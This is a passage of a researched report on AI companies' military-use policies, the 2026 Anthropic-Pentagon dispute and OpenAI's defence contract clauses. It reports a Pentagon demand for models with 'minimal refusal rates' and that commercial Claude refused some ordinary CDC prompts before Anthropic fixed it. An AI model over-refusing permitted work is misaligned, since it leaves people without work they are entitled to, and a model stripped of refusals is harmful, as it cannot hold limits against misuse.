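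Anthropic instead made its policy more detailed. The current version of its *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids customers to develop or use software for firing or aiming weapons. The 2024 version had dropped the ban on use from this clause. The policy still bars battlefield management. Anthropic added that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so a weapons manufacturer may use Claude for work that complies with them. The exception clause for governments is unchanged from 2024.

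### How the companies justified the changes

In January 2024, OpenAI explained its policy change mostly as a matter of clarity. By 2025 and 2026, the companies were giving political reasons. OpenAI argues in its principles that "accountable democratic institutions" should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors", and that democracies should not lack tools their adversaries have. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had been the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks. It described both this and its decision to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party as ways of defending America's lead in AI.

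These arguments justify serving a democracy's armed forces, but they are less useful for deciding where to stop. If elected governments should decide how to use AI, a company has little ground for keeping red lines stricter than the law, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some. OpenAI partly answers this by pointing to weaknesses in oversight, such as officials who defer to a system's output or lack the time to check it, and by promising to help regulators, courts and legislators understand the technology. It also accepts that it is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI. The democratic argument therefore depends on whether regulators, courts and legislators can see what the military is doing with the models, which is hard to establish from outside a classified network.

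The companies also gave their political reasons while they were deciding to seek government customers or after they had decided, so those reasons are weak evidence of what prompted the decision. They are better evidence of which audience each company felt it had to persuade. Google addressed its own employees' objections in 2018, but by 2025 it was writing about competition between countries.

### How to turn policy texts into data

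A researcher can make the comparison systematic in five steps, each of which has its own way of going wrong.

1. **Collect every version.** Companies' own archives and the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, are the best sources. Copies on other sites can mislead. One site's copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) includes the heading on physical harm but none of the examples under it, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that OpenAI had no military ban.
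2. **Record two dates, publication and effect.** A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that someone printed on 3 October 2025 already contains the changelog entry for 29 October. A study of how companies react to events should use the earlier date.
3. **Compare the versions line by line.** Software can mark every added or deleted word. After a complete rewrite, such as OpenAI's in January 2024, it marks almost everything, and a person has to match old rules to new ones by meaning.
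4. **Split the text into clauses, one forbidden use to each, and have two people code them separately.** "Develop or use weapons" makes two clauses, because a company can drop one verb and keep the other, as Anthropic did. The codes could be "no change", "looser" and "stricter", with a separate mark for any exception that applies to governments.
5. **Check how often the coders agree**, then settle the disagreements and record how they were settled.

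Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, applied most of this procedure to a related subject, the rules under which AI companies accept reports of security flaws. They wrote a program that retrieved old versions of these rules from the Internet Archive and found the sections that had changed. This yielded 205 changes relevant to AI across 48 companies. For two companies without usable archives, they relied on public announcements. Two of the researchers then coded the same random sample of 100 passages and agreed well enough for one to code the rest alone.

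### How much agreement is enough

Raw agreement flatters the coders, because two people who guess will sometimes pick the same code. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders actually achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two people code 50 clauses and agree on 42, so observed agreement is 84%. Each of them used "no change" 25 times, "looser" 18 times and "stricter" 7 times. If they had distributed those codes at random, they would both have chosen "no change" for 25% of the clauses (0.5 × 0.5), "looser" for about 13% and "stricter" for about 2%, which makes 40% agreement by chance. Then

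kappa = (0.84 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.73

Piao and colleagues got 0.82, which researchers generally regard as good, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 clauses. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.90.

Kappa also depends on how often clauses change. Most revisions leave most clauses unchanged, so suppose instead that each coder marked 45 of the 50 clauses "no change" and 5 "changed". They would agree on 82% by chance, and the same 42 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.11. A study of military clauses should therefore report the number of clauses in each category as well as kappa. It should also avoid padding the sample with unchanged rules on spam and plagiarism, which would raise raw agreement without showing how well the coders handle difficult cases.

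### What automated coding can and cannot do

The best evidence on how to code the direction of policy change comes from Chinese government documents. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, built a test set of 1,000 pairs of earlier and later directives. Experts judged whether both directives in a pair governed the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed it.

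Two experts labeled a subset of 119 pairs and agreed on whether the directives were related in 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The kappa fell to 0.53 when they had to use all five labels. In 20 pairs, both experts thought the policy had continued, broadened or narrowed, but they chose the same one of those three labels in only seven. Reversals were the easiest to code consistently, because officials usually cite the document they are repealing.

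By analogy, coders should agree easily that OpenAI deleted a ban and Google deleted a list. They will agree less often on whether Anthropic's longer weapons clause of 2025 was stricter or only more explicit. Anyone adapting the scheme should also rename its labels, because Chang and colleagues use "restriction" for a policy that narrows or relaxes. Under that label, narrowing a military ban would count as a restriction even though it gives the customer more freedom.

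Language models without special training did worse than the experts on the five labels. The best reached a kappa of about 0.34, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached no more than 0.29. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A much smaller model that Chang and colleagues trained on the experts' labels reached 0.52, matching the human coders. Nobody has shown that this result, which comes from Chinese directives, also holds for American companies' terms of service, but it suggests that hand-coding a few hundred clauses would be worthwhile.

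Commercial trackers are faster and less careful. A model writes the summaries in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which are marked "not read by a person", and the service has withdrawn some published clauses. Its list of changes also contains false alarms. ConductAtlas (2026) logged a new language menu on OpenAI's page as a change to the usage policy, and on 26 July 2026 it made three entries for OpenAI documents whose relevant text had not changed.

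ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), dated 27 February 2026, is more misleading. It lists the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under modifications to acceptable use. The designation was important, but Anthropic had not changed its policy, and the dispute was about its refusal to do so. A yearly count of policy changes based on this feed would be far too high. The stored copies are more useful than the commentary because each has a date and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later tampering.

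### A cross-section from April 2024

A few famous companies may not be typical. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Nineteen of the developers were American. Klyman collected their policies as they stood in April 2024, read each one line by line, and listed every distinct prohibited use, 127 in all. He then marked which of these uses each developer's policy explicitly mentioned.

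Seven of the 30 developers explicitly barred weapons-related content: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Twenty-six barred misinformation or disinformation, and nine barred political content. Weapons-related content is the closest of these categories to military use, but the two are different. Meta barred weapons-related content and all military use. OpenAI had deleted its military ban three months earlier but still barred weapons-related content. Amazon's relevant limit concerned lethal functions without human control. Klyman coded each prohibition as present or absent, so all three companies count the same.

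Google is not among the seven, although its 2018 principles, which excluded weapons, were still in force. Those principles governed what Google itself would design, while Klyman coded the rules for its customers. A researcher who used only one of the two documents would misjudge Google's position in 2024.

The results also depend on small coding decisions. In an earlier post with the same title, Klyman named six developers that barred weapons content, and Amazon was not among them. Adding one developer changes that total by a sixth, so a later count of, say, five would not be good evidence of a trend until someone had checked each case.

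Even so, if the AI industry had widely shared a norm against weapons work, we would expect more than a quarter of developers to have written it into their terms. Some developers wrote detailed policies, with 69 distinct prohibitions in Anthropic's and 46 in OpenAI's. The industry's early joint guidance did not dwell on weapons either. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published best practices that urged developers to prohibit material harm, and the examples they gave were spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). However, the absence of a weapons clause does not prove approval, because many small developers may never have expected an army as a customer, and all 30 policies contain a general ban on breaking the law.

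The best use of Klyman's study would be to code the same 30 developers again, using his full published table of developers and prohibitions as the baseline. The new team would need to add separate codes for military use as a whole, weapons, battlefield management and autonomous weapons, apply them to both the April 2024 and current policies, and record any exceptions. It should also keep developers that have since closed or stopped releasing models, and note their status, because dropping them could change the average without any company changing its rules.

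### Scoring the companies from 0 to 4

A restrictiveness score makes the direction of change easier to see. The scale here is illustrative, not an established measure:

- **4:** all military use barred
- **3:** weapons barred, along with wider functions such as battlefield management or national security work in general
- **2:** weapons barred, other military work allowed
- **1:** only a few extreme uses barred, such as autonomous weapons without human control
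- **0:** any lawful use, with no further limits from the company

The table scores published texts at three dates. The last column scores what a company's published statements would still prohibit for a military customer that has an exception. The 2023 texts had no exception clause that applied to governments, so that year needs only one column.

| Company | 2018 | 2023 | 2026, ignoring exceptions | 2026, counting exceptions |
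|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No policy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Not yet founded | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta (Llama licence) | No licence | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Google (principles) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If exceptions are ignored, the six scores total 14 in 2023 and 11 in 2026, and the entire fall comes from Google and OpenAI. If exceptions are counted, the 2026 total is 3. Readers who look only at the main prohibitions therefore miss most of the change since 2023. The totals are only a rough guide, because a drop from 4 to 3 may not mean as much as a drop from 1 to 0.

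The difference is clearest at Meta. Its licence would still score 4 for an ordinary user, but for the agencies and contractors it exempted, Meta referred to responsible and ethical uses and published no list of forbidden ones. Anthropic scores 1 with exceptions because by February 2026 the limits it was defending in its dispute with the Pentagon covered fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It would have scored 2 in 2024, when it said its weapons restrictions still applied to government customers.

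In October 2025, OpenAI began to require approval for national security work, which set up a procedure for working with the military. A chart that ignored exceptions could make this change look like growing reluctance to do such work. OpenAI's score would drop from 4 to 2 in January 2024, when only the weapons rule remained, and rise to 3 in October 2025.

Other coders could reasonably disagree with some scores. Google's 2018 principles also excluded certain surveillance, which might justify a 3, and OpenAI's approval rule covers so much of what a defence ministry does that a strict coder might give it a 4 in the fourth column. The scores for Amazon and Microsoft are the least certain, because their limits are spread across several sets of service terms. None of these changes would eliminate the gap between the last two columns.

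Google is the only one of the six companies with a score above zero in 2018, which limits what the scores can establish about a norm. In 2022, several new companies wrote bans before any army had asked to buy their models. The fall in scores after 2023 therefore starts from rules that were recent and had required the companies to give up very little.

### Vague words and freedom of action

Shoker argues that the texts changed because leading AI companies have no coherent policy on military use. Their published rules, she says, are "vague by design" and change often, which lets executives keep their options open. Her example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms in which, according to Bloomberg, contractors were using OpenAI's open models. In February 2026 a spokesperson replied that the use would have to comply with the usage policy. But the model's task was to turn spoken commands into digital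 ones, and whether that counts as helping build or use a weapon depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole system.

Shoker makes the same objection to OpenAI's pledge that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons, a red line that also appears in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. A model could be part of such a weapon without directing it. She suggests that readers should look more closely when a company describes its work as not "offensive" or not "kinetic", and cites Google's 2018 claim that its work on Maven was "non-offensive".

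Shoker's claim that the policies are vague by design is difficult to prove. She was close to the drafting at one company, but she presents these as her opinions and draws only on public reporting. The vagueness could also have an innocent explanation, since a policy for hundreds of millions of users has to be short and no list could anticipate every military task. But if brevity were the whole reason, a company should be willing to answer a direct question about what its words cover. Felix's refusal to say whether OpenAI's ban on harm applied to all military use is therefore better evidence for Shoker's claim than the vague wording itself.

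Anthropic's record partly contradicts her. Its weapons clause has become more precise with each revision since 2024, and the latest version names targeting and fire control. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a report that the company's surveillance rule was broader than its competitors', with fewer exemptions. OpenAI's rule at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which might leave room for monitoring that the law authorises. But Anthropic could keep its options open without vague wording, because its broad exception clause allowed it to agree different terms with a government in private.

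Policy texts also contain almost no information about enforcement. Klyman's earlier post reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Developers that release their models for download, as Meta does, have few ways to know how people use them. OpenAI has criticised rivals for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work.

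Private contracts are the largest gap in the public record. Klyman points out that a weapons manufacturer whose use would break a developer's public policy may have negotiated its own terms. Regulators and the public may still believe that the published rules apply.

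## Contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

Two lawsuits in 2026 made some of these terms public. Anthropic sued the government after the Pentagon blacklisted it, which brought months of confidential negotiation into court files. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

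### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under each agreement, and actual spending may be lower. The CDAO promised "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, but did not include the terms of the agreements in the announcement.

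The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) made many of the terms public fourteen months later. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". This joint development went well beyond selling access to a chatbot. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy, train its staff and tell it what their next models might be able to do. Engineers and policy staff from all four would also join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game.

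All four agreements mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the companies' red lines, because the companies had agreed to work on autonomous systems long before they defended limits on autonomous weapons. The term "autonomous systems" is too broad to prove her point, since it also covers unarmed reconnaissance drones. The agreements are better evidence of the gap between public and private rules. Anthropic's published policy barred "battlefield management applications", yet the company agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, presumably under its exception for governments.

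The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment.

### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its public ones. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 defence staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. By January 2026 its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see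 directly what the Pentagon did with the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the administration now also calls the Department of War), made the demand general policy in a memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

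Hegseth's memorandum also shows that these uses included attacks. One of its projects would use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", the danger that AI systems won't reliably do what people intend.

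OpenAI faced the same demand on GenAI.mil. On 9 February it announced that the military would get ChatGPT there, after months of deliberation over whether employees would accept it, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026).

### Anthropic's refusal

When Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei and Judge Lin pointed out that these threats are inconsistent, because the first treats the company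 as a danger and the second as essential.

On 26 February Anthropic refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He thought the law had fallen behind, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

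He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because of the present state of the technology. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier systems were not yet reliable enough to run them and that the necessary oversight did not exist. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

The limit on weapons is therefore not a red line in the strict sense, because Anthropic never ruled out such weapons under all circumstances. The company could drop the limit without changing its moral views if its model became more reliable and oversight improved. Researchers who code company limits should record the reason for each limit along with the rule, since limits based on reliability may be temporary.

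### The designation and two court cases

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

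Anthropic had kept two limits despite a heavy penalty, as the narrowing reading predicts some company would. But Legro counted penalties for violators as a sign of a durable norm, and in this case the company that kept the limits was penalized while its competitors got the work.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and each led to a separate case (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). The California case concerned a provision that Congress passed after a 2010 report on threats to military computer networks. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the designation made under this provision on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond,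 and had misapplied the statute.

The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August the government had backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Its only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Judge Lin doubted that too, because officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling does not require it to accept any supplier's limits.

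Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation, made under a 2018 procurement law, was then still before the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems as a security risk that the law covers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that he had not exceeded his powers (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

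The rulings reach opposite results under different laws, so both can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but Judge Lin rejected Hegseth's wider ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

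### OpenAI's red lines and its contract, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The next day OpenAI published three red lines with extracts from the contract, and on 2 March it added stronger wording on surveillance. The table compares the contract wording with those red lines and the usage policy then in force.

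| Subject | Public rule or statement | Published contract wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military work in general | No national security use without OpenAI's approval | "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | One approval covers every lawful purpose |
| Weapons | No weapons development, procurement or use | No general limit in the extracts | The extracts limit only autonomous weapons |
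| Autonomous weapons | No use to "direct" them | No use to "independently direct" them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The limit applies only where another rule already requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | Not to be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, including through purchased data | Drops the word "mass" but adds a test of intent |
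| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones, such as "social credit" scores | None that existing rules reserve for a human decision-maker | Again depends on other rules |
| Defence intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Excluded without a new agreement | None published | Outsiders cannot check it |

The row on autonomous weapons matters most, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack. OpenAI's clause applies only to weapons for which a rule requires human control, but the public red line has no such condition.

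OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The extracts only partly support this. They cite the 2023 version of the directive, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten, who had consulted a specialist in national security law, thought the meaning of "lawful" would normally change with the law. The question became practical in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

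The surveillance wording goes further than the red line in one respect, because it covers data that the government buys, the gap Amodei had complained about. But American agencies that intercept foreign communications also pick up Americans' messages, and they call this incidental. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, did not believe that the contract excluded the NSA.

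In defending its contract, OpenAI relied more on its safeguards than on the contract's wording. It runs the model in the cloud, controls the software that screens its use, has engineers with security clearances involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. OpenAI argued that these measures protect better than a usage policy alone. Judge Lin's findings support that argument in Anthropic's case, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop a breach.

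Astral Codex Ten objected that an AI in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human drone pilot does. It also asked whether OpenAI's software would block a lawful use that crossed one of the company's red lines. If not, the safeguards add little to the law. If so, OpenAI has a power over lawful military use that the Pentagon said no supplier could have.

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on Windows on Theory that a killer drone run from the cloud was never realistic, because armies want autonomous drones mainly to evade jamming, which requires a model on the drone itself. He also thought the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built, not the contract's language. The February contract has a section headed "System Oversight" that might show who controls those safeguards, but the government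 redacted all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Another released document, labelled P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document was an early draft by the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

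The evidence is mixed on whether the parties signed the version with the phrase. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Another document shows that both parties signed a version of P00003 on 6 February. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if the parties had signed that version and later replaced it.

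The Pentagon evidently wanted the clause, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. It will remain unclear whether OpenAI ever signed it until the government releases the correct document. The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, but the text is redacted.

Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean little or no safeguarding, but a customer could also want it for more ordinary reasons. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Even on this milder interpretation, such a clause would be awkward for OpenAI, because a model that almost never refuses can't do much to enforce a red line.

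### Eight companies in May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on its secret and higher-level networks. They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Early reports, such as Deutsche Welle's, left out Oracle, so a dataset compiled from those reports would omit it.

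The list does not show that all eight companies gave up a limit. OpenAI and Google had dropped published restrictions, but Microsoft never had a ban, Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Reflection had still not released a model to the public two months later. A rising number of suppliers also partly reflects the Pentagon's wish to avoid depending on any one vendor, which the announcement gave as an aim.

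The public does not know whether the eight companies accepted the same terms. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the department had given no details of the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use. She requested their full text by 20 July and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic.

The answer to her second question would help explain the dispute. If OpenAI got wording that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic, the dispute was at least partly about Anthropic itself, as Judge Lin concluded about the punishment. If both companies saw the same wording, OpenAI accepted limits that Anthropic considered too weak. OpenAI has said it asked for its terms to be available to every laboratory, and that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

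### Who should decide what the military may do?

Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a veto over operational decisions. In support, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission, and a company doesn't answer to voters if people die because of the delay.

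Michael also cited a remark by an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to it.

Anthropic largely accepts the principle. Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. A limit that a customer knows about before signing is different from a veto during a battle, because the customer can buy elsewhere. Exceptions decided in real time blur this difference, which is a good reason to settle them in advance. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, the customer could not buy elsewhere and a few companies would in effect have made national policy, but that was not the situation in 2026.

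The Pentagon's argument also assumes that the law covers the uses in dispute. Warren noted that no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon can buy large sets of commercial data that include Americans' personal information. Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* inferred from the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. However, OpenAI believed after its talks with the Pentagon that the Pentagon considers domestic mass surveillance illegal.

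Both could be right, because the words have special meanings. Astral Codex Ten explains that intelligence officials may gather millions of Americans' records and say they are "collecting" them only when someone searches the database. Members of Congress can't read the contracts, which matters if elected government is to set the limits, because Congress would have to change the law.

Other critics think the companies' limits are too weak. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ruled out helping people choose targets. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". Trump had already ordered that Claude be phased out, but his order allowed six months to do it. This use would not have crossed either of Anthropic's limits as long as people made the final decision. When Bloomberg asked Amodei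 whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Barak thought OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and called that "a very heavy burden".

Concerns about reliability are also a weak basis for limiting autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten gives the ability to refuse an illegal order, such as one to fire on protesters, as one reason to value human soldiers. A perfectly accurate machine that always obeyed would remove that check. Amodei's statement touches on this when he praises the judgment of professional troops, but most of his argument would no longer apply once the machines became reliable.

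Khlaaf objected to both sides' positions. She thought it worrying that private companies could determine such matters at all, whether by recommending targets or setting guardrails, because international law assigns these duties to states. In her view, a stricter contract would not solve the problem.

### What contracts can measure

Contracts become public late and in pieces. The terms of the July 2025 contracts became public fourteen months later, so a study that ended in 2025 would have recorded four awards and no limits. Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions to protect military secrets and commercial information. The Intercept found no oversight section in its documents on Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because in September it was still waiting for the contracts that put those companies on classified networks.

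The public may not know that a contract exists. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Readers need a registered account to view the contract in the government's procurement database.

A dataset of military AI contracts should record when the parties signed, when the text became public and who released it. It should also list each contract's maximum value separately from the amount paid. Coders will need to be able to mark a clause "unknown" as well as "forbidden" or "allowed", and any summary should state how many clauses are unknown, so that readers do not mistake a redacted limit for no limit.

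A limit's effectiveness depends only partly on its wording. In the previous section, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 1 out of 4 for what their published statements would still prohibit a military customer from doing, but their terms had different strengths.

| Question | Anthropic, Claude Gov terms to February 2026 | OpenAI, classified agreement from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid anything that the law allows? | Yes, two kinds of use | Unclear, since most of the published limits depend on existing rules |
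| Can the company see a breach? | No | OpenAI says yes, through its own software and staff |
| Can the company stop a breach as it happens? | No | OpenAI says yes, but the oversight section is redacted |
| Does it survive a change in Pentagon policy? | Yes, because the terms name the uses themselves | Disputed |

The court files may be more useful evidence than the contracts. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the government filed most of them as part of its record in the California case. A researcher could compare the drafts line by line and list which words each side gave up and when. This would be a rare chance to see how much a company was willing to concede before it refused, which a signed contract does not show.

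## Hiring, departures and staff protest, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified networks and needs people who understand the customer. It has hired several at a senior level since 2024. Others have moved from AI companies into the armed forces and arms makers. Over the same years, some staff protested against military contracts and a few resigned over them. Changing jobs is harder than signing a letter, so these moves ought to be good evidence of how people feel about military work, but most public information about them comes from news stories about well-known individuals.

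### Moves between AI companies and defence

In June 2024, five months after deleting its ban on "military and warfare", OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. He is a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command. OpenAI presented him as a cybersecurity expert, and he joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* objected that the company was using safety concerns to push the appointment through.

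In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier, as "senior counselor for national security modernization". As secretary he had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. That policy favours suppliers like OpenAI. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing to hire prominent officials to strengthen its government business.

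The difference in how OpenAI explained the two appointments may be better evidence about norms than the appointments themselves. By 2026 OpenAI no longer seemed to need a purely defensive justification. But a board member and a paid adviser do different jobs, so these two cases can only suggest that norms changed.

Caroline Zier's job would be easy to misclassify in a career dataset. The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts her in charge of the company's limits, but the article gives her title as lead for national security strategic initiatives, which could just as well involve winning contracts. The photo caption places her at a different organisation. She spent more than 15 years in defence policy, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, but it is less clear whether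 she decides what OpenAI refuses to do.

Some ties to the military involve no change of employer. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They were to advise the Army part-time and keep their civilian careers, so a count of job changes would exclude them. It would also exclude OpenAI engineers who worked on the company's partnership with Anduril, an American arms maker, formed in late 2024 to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's data on drone threats.

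There is less evidence on researchers who left AI companies for arms makers. The clearest case is Helsing's chief scientist, a prominent researcher who came from Facebook's AI laboratory. This one case doesn't show how many colleagues would consider a similar move.

### What job adverts show

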